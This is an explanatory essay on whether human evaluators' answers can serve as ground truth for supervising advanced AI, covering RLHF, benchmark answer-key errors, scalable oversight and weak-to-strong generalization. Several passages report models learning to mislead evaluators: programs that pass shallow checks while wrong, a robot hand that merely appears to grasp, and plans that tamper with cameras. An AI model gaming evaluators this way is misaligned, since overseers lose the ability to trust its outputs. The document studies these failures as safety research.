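# Can human evaluators' answers to hard questions serve as ground truth for supervising advanced AI models?

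## What does it mean to use human answers as ground truth?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which teaches it to continue text but not to answer questions well. They then train it further to improve its answers, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Ground truth means the answers they treat as correct when they train or score the model. Much of it has come from people, including contractors, specialists, and users who click on the reply they prefer.

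Using human answers as ground truth raises few problems on easy questions. For example, almost any evaluator (a person who answers a question or judges a model's answer, usually under a time limit) can recognise the correct name of the president of the United States. But developers also want models to write long programs, assess medical evidence and do research, and on these tasks an evaluator may well approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. The damage depends on how developers use the answer, why the question is hard, and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

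### Three uses of human answers

The company OpenAI used human answers in three ways when it developed its model InstructGPT in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to improve its earlier model GPT-3.

The contractors first wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) to show the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the model learned to imitate them. When human answers are used this way, the model is also trained to copy any factual errors they contain.

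For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked several of the model's own replies by quality, and further training made the model more likely to produce replies of the kind they ranked highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines it as collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model. The reward model is a second model that learns to predict human ratings and takes the evaluators' place during training. Without it, the method would be far too slow and expensive. In InstructGPT's final stage, the language model was trained on about 31,000 prompts that no contractor had labelled, and the reward model did all the scoring. A substitute for human evaluators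 is still needed because their ratings remain expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of a single human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a rating from a leading AI model at less than a cent.

The usual reward model gives every reply a score $r$ and treats the chance that an evaluator prefers reply A to reply B as

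$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%. Training the reward model adjusts the scores until these chances match the evaluators' recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model to raise its average score, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Correctness affects the scores only to the extent that evaluators preferred correct replies, and Lambert notes that the preferred reply in such data is often not correct. Evaluators choose among the replies they are shown, all of which may be wrong. Still, people generally find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so ratings should be usable on somewhat harder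 questions than demonstrations are.

Finally, developers score finished models against people's answers. OpenAI asked its contractors to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The same pool of people had supplied the training data, so a misconception common to the pool would have raised this score. OpenAI repeated the comparison with contractors who had produced no training data, and their preferences were about the same. That is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

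Many tests of AI models use a fixed answer key instead of fresh ratings. The key can also be wrong, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. *SALUS* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for turning ordinary questions into database queries, explains that these mistakes survive because checking an answer takes expensive expert review, and modern benchmarks are too large to review in full.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers refine a model. For mathematics and programming, they rely heavily on automatic rewards, which compare the model's final answer with a stored one or run its program against a set of tests. These rewards may still depend on human answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer may do the scoring using a reference answer written by an expert, and that each new task still needs a new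 reference answer or set of tests.

### Truth, judgement and predicted judgement

In discussions of human feedback, it is easy to confuse three things: the correct answer, what an evaluator concludes in the time allowed, and what a reward model predicts the evaluator would conclude. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol ($R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$). One of the paper's tasks shows how much the three can differ. A model writes a program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem, and the question is whether the program is correct.

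A program is correct if it gives the right output for every permitted input, whether or not anyone has checked. To measure correctness, researchers need a gold label, which is an answer from a more reliable process than the one they are testing. Wen and colleagues took their problems from a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. A program could pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so the gold label is itself an approximation, though a much better one than a hurried opinion.

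The evaluators were students with experience in the programming language. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings of text. If an incorrect program works on small inputs but fails on large ones, an evaluator who tries two or three small inputs will probably approve it.

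This evaluator does not take part in training. Normally a reward model would stand in, but there were too few human judgements of programs to train one, so the researchers wrote a rule that imitated the students' habits. The rule gives a program full reward if it passes the two simplest tests and no reward otherwise. The program that breaks on large inputs is wrong, but a person would likely approve it and the rule gives it full reward, so training produces more programs like it.

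The researchers also measured the correlations between these quantities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. A student's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with another student's, 0.59 with the rule, and only 0.49 with actual correctness. The rule therefore predicted a student's verdicts nearly as well as another student's verdicts did, and better than actual correctness did. These figures come from one task and ten students, and I would not expect the exact values to carry over to other work.

 

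The ordering matters more than the values. When a developer improves a reward model's predictions, they match the evaluators' answers more closely, but any errors in those answers remain.

### Why a question is hard

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Few people could write down the rule they use to recognise a bus in a photograph, yet everyone can do it. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judgement can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

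Sometimes an answer takes too long to check. The ten-minute program is one example. In another task from Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in supervising agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own and may act faster than a person can review. Paying evaluators to spend more time would help with such questions.

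Extra time helps much less when a person lacks the relevant knowledge. Someone with no medical training may misjudge a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time, while a doctor gets it right at once. Such questions also have gold labels, but an expert has to supply them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using these questions in research by giving them to non-experts, trying out some form of help, and scoring the results against the experts' answers.

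In other cases, evaluators cannot see the facts they need to judge correctly. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, but saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. More time or expertise would not have helped evaluators who had only those images.

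Nobody knows the answers to some questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. A panel of the best of them would have labelled the claim true, and their agreement would have made the label seem reliable. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led the field to abandon the idea. Such questions may matter more as models improve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from computation than from knowing facts about the universe that people have not learned.

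One question can belong to several of these kinds. For example, finding a security flaw in a large program takes both time and expertise. Researchers can also study some kinds better than others, because an experiment that counts human mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Such experiments must use questions that someone can answer, so any conclusion about questions that nobody can answer is an extrapolation.

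Questions of value raise a different difficulty because people dispute whether they have correct answers. Lambert contrasts asking who is president with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better. Judgements such as whether a remark counts as hate speech fall between these. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers two statistical models for such tasks. In one, each item has a single true label, and an annotator (a person who labels data) makes a mistake by choosing a different one. In the other, the true label can differ from person to person, so two annotators may disagree without either being wrong. The paper also provides a way to test which model fits a dataset better. A developer can use this test to judge whether averaging the labels makes sense, but a pattern of disagreement cannot show whether a moral question has a correct answer.

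### Random and systematic error

When a question has a correct answer, evaluators' errors can be random or systematic. A random error follows no pattern that a model could learn, as when a tired evaluator clicks the wrong button. A systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of question, as when evaluators keep approving programs that fail only on large inputs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random errors, which make labels more variable, and systematic errors, which push them consistently in some direction.

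Chew and colleagues make this more exact by treating a label as a measurement. For tasks with a single true label, they write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label and the other terms are sources of error. $\beta_j$ is error from the item, such as an ambiguous sentence or a blurred image that even careful annotators can mislabel. $\rho_i$ is error from the person, such as the missing medical knowledge in the vitamin D example, and it recurs whenever that person labels something similar. $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing slip, as when someone marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" true on one occasion and false on the next.

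Asking more people reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. If nine evaluators each independently get one question in five wrong, the majority is wrong on only about one in fifty. If all nine share a misunderstanding, the majority is wrong whenever that misunderstanding applies, and ninety evaluators who shared it would do no better. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same problem in data that researchers extract from scientific papers. Comparing independent sources can expose a single misprint. But when papers repeat the same misreading of a unit, the wrong value can become the majority, and no purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the truth. Doing so requires outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where each number came from.

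Whether errors in human feedback are mostly random or mostly systematic is partly an open question. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while ratings by AI models have little noise but more bias. This is encouraging, since enough data can average noise away. But the rule is about preference data in general, and Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic flaws on the tasks that people find hardest to judge. Both views can be right, because people who cannot check an answer have to judge it by something else, perhaps its length or confident tone, and if they all rely on the same feature, they will err in the same direction.

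### Repairing judgement or looking past it

One response is to keep people as the source of ground truth and improve their judgement, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods include splitting a hard question into easier ones and having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Evaluators can also use independent checks such as tests and proof checkers. The same paper reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better judges or better tools will be enough on their own, because human judgement has limits that neither removes.

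The other response starts from the possibility that the model has latent knowledge, which is information that its evaluators lack and that it may not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The model's predictions may depend on the tampering, but a person who sees only the predicted footage would approve the plan. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) looks for such information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The aim is to find patterns that track the truth even when the model's output does not.

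On this view, training should aim at the model's beliefs, meaning what its internal state or consistent behaviour indicates it takes to be true, regardless of what it says. The word "belief" need not imply a humanlike mind. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses it in a practical sense, in which a model has a belief about a question to the extent that a single inferred degree of confidence predicts its responses to many different prompts about that question.

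Each position could fail. Better human judgement doesn't help on questions that people would get wrong with any amount of assistance. A model's beliefs can be false, and before developers can use them, they must be able to distinguish what the model believes from what it predicts people would say.

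## How often are people wrong on hard questions?

Measured error rates on hard questions range from about one answer in ten, for physicists working in their own specialty, to about two in three, for well-trained people working outside theirs. The rate depends on who answers, how long they have, and how researchers determine which answer is correct.

### Specialists and outsiders

The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of several hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject wrote the questions, and each writer's answer was treated as the correct one. Other specialists in the same subject chose that answer 65% of the time.

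Rein and colleagues also gave the questions to people with similar training in a different subject. They could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but scored only 34%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. Someone who knew the answer to one question in eight and guessed the rest would have done about as well.

The specialists' score probably understates what they know, because it counts both their slips and the question writers' mistakes against them. It rose to 74% when the researchers set aside clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. The outsiders' score is low partly because writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. GPQA therefore shows that a good scientific training, a search engine and half an hour barely help on some questions, but it doesn't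 show that educated people miss two-thirds of all technical questions. An evaluator who rates a model's answers outside their own subject may have less to work with than the outsiders did. The best model in the 2023 paper scored 39%, and models have since overtaken the specialists as well.

### Errors in the answer key

Specialists also make mistakes when they write the official answers to test questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 doctoral-level questions that the leading models of the time could not answer. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own search tool and independent specialists to compare the official answers with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the research contradicted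 about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* gives a more exact estimate of the contradicted share, 29% plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

The exam's makers responded with their own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the same post. On the health-focused questions they examined, the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting specialist is enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how they count disagreement. Neither audit's figure is exact, because published research can be wrong and specialists can misread it. But even an 18% error rate is a serious problem for an exam meant to rank the best models, because a model that answers every question correctly would score about 82%.

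The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check the answer in full, which explains part of the error rate. The selection rule raised it further. The makers kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the official one, even if the official one is wrong. Suppose that writers get 5% of their answers wrong, and that models fail 20% of the questions with correct official answers and all of those with wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the makers would keep 19 with correct answers and 5 with wrong ones, so about one in five of the remaining answers would be wrong, four times the original rate. Any test that developers build by keeping the questions models get "wrong" will collect mistakes in this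 way unless someone checks the answers afterwards.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of chemistry and biology questions, and the exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Such vetting removes the errors that reviewers can detect, but an audit against the literature will miss any mistake that the literature repeats.

Physicists who worked more slowly made fewer errors, but still a noticeable number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading specialist would need up to about a day to solve a typical problem without AI. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and the contributing specialist's solution served as the gold label.

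OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to score in the high eighties, or roughly 44 of 50 problems. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post by Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists who ran the project, describing what happened when the researchers looked into the apparent mistakes. The model did not change its answers, and in several cases the specialists found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. After the corrections, the model had 49 of the 50 problems right, which suggests that about five of the specialists' answers, or one in ten, were wrong at first.

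The specialists used the model's answers to find where to look for errors, but confirmed the errors by rechecking their own work, so Tabarrok goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. The one-in-ten figure could also be too low. The researchers had a reason to recheck a problem when the model and the specialist disagreed, but not when both had made the same mistake. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long number, but possible if both relied on the same flawed paper. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which could lead to shared mistakes too.

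### Judging work that has no answer key

Much professional work has no single correct answer, so researchers measure how often qualified people agree. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a 2025 test of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which shows only that it matched their judgments nearly as often as they matched one another's.

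Agreement was much lower in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field to judge research proposals. A model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, then 60 minutes to discuss their disagreements in pairs, after which they could revise their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

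Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Researchers were always compared with those from the other discussion pair, so the rise can't come from two people persuading each other. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the gold label. Other researchers' scores matched these labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

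The paper calls 77% the estimated accuracy of experienced researchers, but the figure measures their agreement with one colleague on the pairs where that colleague was most confident. For an ordinary pair of proposals, the 53% figure better indicates how reliable a second opinion is.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little time to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to confusing text, and more time should fix both. Another 9% arose because one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, which may take an experiment to settle. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance,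 novelty and feasibility should count. More reading would not settle those disagreements, and they may have no correct answer.

In Baig and colleagues' tests, models matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Fable 5 did narrowly better than chance, and all the other models' scores were consistent with guessing.

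A low score could also mean that a model has sound priorities that differ from the researchers', but some of the failures are clearly faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although order has no bearing on research quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original research question, despite instructions not to.

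### Why agreement is not accuracy

Turning an agreement rate into an accuracy rate requires an assumption about how people's mistakes are related. Suppose two graders answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability $p$, and they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 70% of the questions, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.70$$

and, assuming they do better than chance, $p$ is about 0.82. On the same assumption, the 77% agreement in TASTE would mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. GDPval's 71% would correspond to about 82%, though its graders could also declare a tie, so the formula fits it only roughly.

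Now suppose the graders share a misconception that leads both of them to the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions. On the others, they err independently and are right 75% of the time. They still agree on 70% of all the questions:

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times (0.75^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.70$$

But each grader is now right on only $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ of them. Someone who saw only the graders' answers would find the same agreement rate in both cases.

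Assuming that people err independently puts their average accuracy at 82%, which is close to the highest possible figure. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the 30% of questions on which they disagree add 15 points to their average accuracy. They could both be right on all of the remaining 70%, or both wrong on all of them, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

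In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students' verdicts would have been about $0.49 \times 0.49$, or 0.24. It was 0.63, so the students tended to go wrong on the same programs. This was one small experiment, but if evaluators in GDPval also shared mistakes, their 71% agreement could reflect less than 82% accuracy.

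Agreement is much better evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible answers. Two people who make separate mistakes in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. When GPT-6 Astra and a physicist reach the same unguessable result, they are probably both right, unless they started from the same faulty formula. A choice between two proposals has only two outcomes, so two poor judges will often agree by chance.

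### Where no better source exists

Researchers can count mistakes only on questions that have a gold label, so the known error rates don't come from the hardest questions. Experiments of this kind can't confirm that error rates are higher on harder questions than these, though it would be natural to expect so.

A similar problem affects measurements of what models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This works well when people have actually done the tasks, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR's longest tasks more often rely on a guess at the human time. There were also few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from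 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models complete more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Results on such tasks are harder to interpret than results on programming tasks, because no automatic check can establish what score an argument deserves.

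Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, believe that the difficulty has already reached the answer keys. They write that "humans can no longer reliably generate verified, challenging questions and ground-truth answers", and they call this situation the post-comprehension regime. In it, existing tests fail to measure significant improvements in the best models, for at least one of four reasons:

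- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- They cannot verify a proposed answer.
- They cannot evaluate a long answer as a whole.
- They cannot tell a truly hard question from an ambiguous one.

Their main evidence is how quickly models master new tests. Models took about three years to pass 90% on a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. By 2025, a model could score 93% on that year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as soon as it was released. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in December 2025 even on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems can take specialists days.

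This is good evidence that people are struggling to write hard enough questions of this type, but it does little to show that they can't verify the answers. A model can score 93% against a human answer key only if nearly all of the key is right, or if the model makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. It is unlikely to make the same mistakes on problems whose answers can't be guessed.

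The physics problems allow a more direct test. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could write within certain limits, and the best model failed only one. People may indeed be close to running out of hard calculations that a specialist can finish in a day. However, the researchers did not reject problems that models could solve, and they discouraged contributors from submitting important open problems, so they were not trying as hard as they could to find problems that models would fail.

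The specialists did better at verification. They could recognise and correct their own errors, but they might not have noticed many of them if a model had not disagreed. In this field, then, people can still verify answers, though not reliably at the first attempt. The one problem that every model failed also shows that difficulty and ambiguity can be hard to separate. It asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depends partly on wordplay in the question.

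The physics test compared only final results, so it didn't measure whether the specialists could judge a model's full reasoning in a long answer. The near-random agreement in TASTE is more relevant to long answers, but the proposals came from a model that was no longer the strongest available, and many of the disagreements were about open questions or priorities. People also had trouble judging research proposals long before any model could write one, so the result doesn't show that models' work has become too hard for people to understand.

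Marro and colleagues propose that people should stop certifying whole answers and rule only on specific alleged errors. They had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's and look for mistakes in the answers. A panel of models ruled on each alleged mistake. If the panel was not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided, spending about 90 hours in total. Each model, when tested as a replacement for these people, reached the same verdict as they did between 87% and 93% of the time. Even GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that was by far the weakest at solving the problems, agreed with them 93% of the time.

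Marro and colleagues take this to suggest that a judge can check a narrow claim about work the judge could not produce. That may be right, but the figure is again a rate of agreement. The human judges were also allowed to consult language models, which could have led them to make the same errors as the models. The method can establish only that an answer is wrong. If no critic finds a mistake, the answer may be correct or the critics may be too weak, so the number of errors they find is at best a minimum.

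## What does a model learn from answers that are partly wrong?

A model trained on labels that are 80% correct can end up right almost every time, as accurate as the labels, or less accurate than them. The outcome depends mostly on which examples are mislabeled.

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 800 of the labels are correct. If the 200 errors are random, the correct rule still fits the labels best, and a model that learns it can answer nearly all 1,000 questions correctly. Now suppose the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of question, such as probability puzzles on which most people's intuition fails. A model can learn the correct rule for the other 800 questions and the evaluators' mistake for the puzzles, in which case it matches every label but answers only 800 questions correctly.

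In both cases a perfectly truthful model agrees with only 800 labels, so it scores 80%. If the errors are random, this does little harm, because no other model can do better on new questions labelled the same way. If the errors are systematic, a model that copies the mistake scores 100%, and developers who choose models by their scores will prefer it to the truthful one.

Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If more than half the labels are wrong on some kind of yes-or-no question that the model can recognise, the wrong answer fits those labels better than the right one. The table assumes that the model gives the best-fitting answer for each kind of question and cannot distinguish between questions of the same kind.

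| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Questions the model gets right | Labels the model matches |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | about 800 |
| On all 200 questions of one kind | 800 | 1,000 |
| On 200 of 250 questions of one kind | 750 | 950 |
| On 200 of 500 questions of one kind | 1,000 | 800 |

In the third row the model is less accurate than its labels, because it extends the evaluators' mistake to 50 questions that they got right. In the fourth row the model does not repeat the mistake, because the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones.

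Random errors can also do harm. On a rare kind of question, wrong labels can outnumber right ones by chance, and a model that trains for too long may memorise individual mistakes.

Still, a model that imitates people can outperform them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives five reasons. The first is that random errors tend to cancel out, so a model that consistently gives the average answer avoids much of the noise in people's answers. Another is that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will answer like an entomologist. The model doesn't gain this advantage on subjects where the people who write most know least. Cunningham notes that GPT-4, when asked about people born under Virgo, listed their supposed traits as if they were facts.

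### Models that copy human mistakes

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin and colleagues published in 2021, measured this kind of copying. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they were better at reproducing what people write, including misconceptions. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The models were early ones, and Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered the scores. The mistakes also came from the models' initial training text, not from labels.

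Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can leave a model worse than before if the human supervision contains errors. They cite an experiment from *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) in which models were fine-tuned on 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with roughly half the answers wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 37.4% to 20.2%. Two other models lost about three and four points.

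Human mistakes explain only part of the drop. Language models had extracted the answers from educational and quiz websites and rewritten them, and they probably introduced some of the errors. When Wang and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8%. The better answers prevented nearly all of the loss but brought no gain. Even a set of web answers that GPT-4o had approved lowered the score on school arithmetic from 85% to 71%, so the style of the answers may have caused some of the drop.

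The flawed answers were still useful as material to critique. Wang and colleagues showed the model each question with its web answer and trained it to write GPT-4o's critique of that answer. The model's average rose to 48.6%. This worked because a more capable model could point out the mistakes, but developers have no such model when they are training their most capable one.

### A weak model in place of the evaluator

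What happens when the student knows more than whoever labels its training data? Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with two models, a weak one in the place of the human evaluator and a strong one in the place of a future model that surpasses people. The work was done at OpenAI and has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then let it label new questions. It makes mistakes, and its labels are called weak labels.
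2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if every label had been correct. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, an old image classifier called AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images and labelled them for a stronger vision model. This student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was $(64.2 - 56.6)/(74.9 - 56.6)$, or about 0.42. A second, less capable student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at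 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% when trained on correct labels. A student with a high PGR can therefore be wrong more often than one with a low PGR.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest students using up to ten million times the computing power of the smallest supervisors. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

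- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students.
- On chess puzzles, it was near 0 with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.
- On predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

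The third task is closest to actual practice because developers use it to build the reward models for RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further improvements will probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

The students copied some mistakes. A student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have agreed with some wrong answers. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers. However, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

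Training a model on flawed labels can also make correct answers easier to extract from its internal activations. For some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, on correct answers. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time on one already fine-tuned on flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

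### Letting the student disagree

If a strong model starts out with better answers than its supervisor, developers can try to stop the labels from overriding them. Burns and colleagues did this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises any difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Their version adds a penalty for departing from the student's own best guess:

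$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

$f$ is the probability the student gives to "true", $f_w$ is the weak model's probability, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the first probability equals the second. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose the weak model gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 70%. Ordinary training moves the student's estimate down towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the largest value in the paper, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student becomes more confident in its own answer. $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student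 has time to learn the task from the weak labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method helped little, or made results worse, when the two models were similar in strength. It also depended on knowing roughly what share of the statements were true, since the rounding cut-off was set so that exactly half of each batch counted as true. The method reinforces whatever answers the student already tends to give, including any human misconceptions it learned from its training text.

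Different methods helped on other tasks. In chess, it helped to use a series of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. For predicting preferences, further training on the conversations without labels raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. A simpler method was to keep only the labels in which the weak model was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but not when 70% to 80% were.

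### When a student can exceed its teacher

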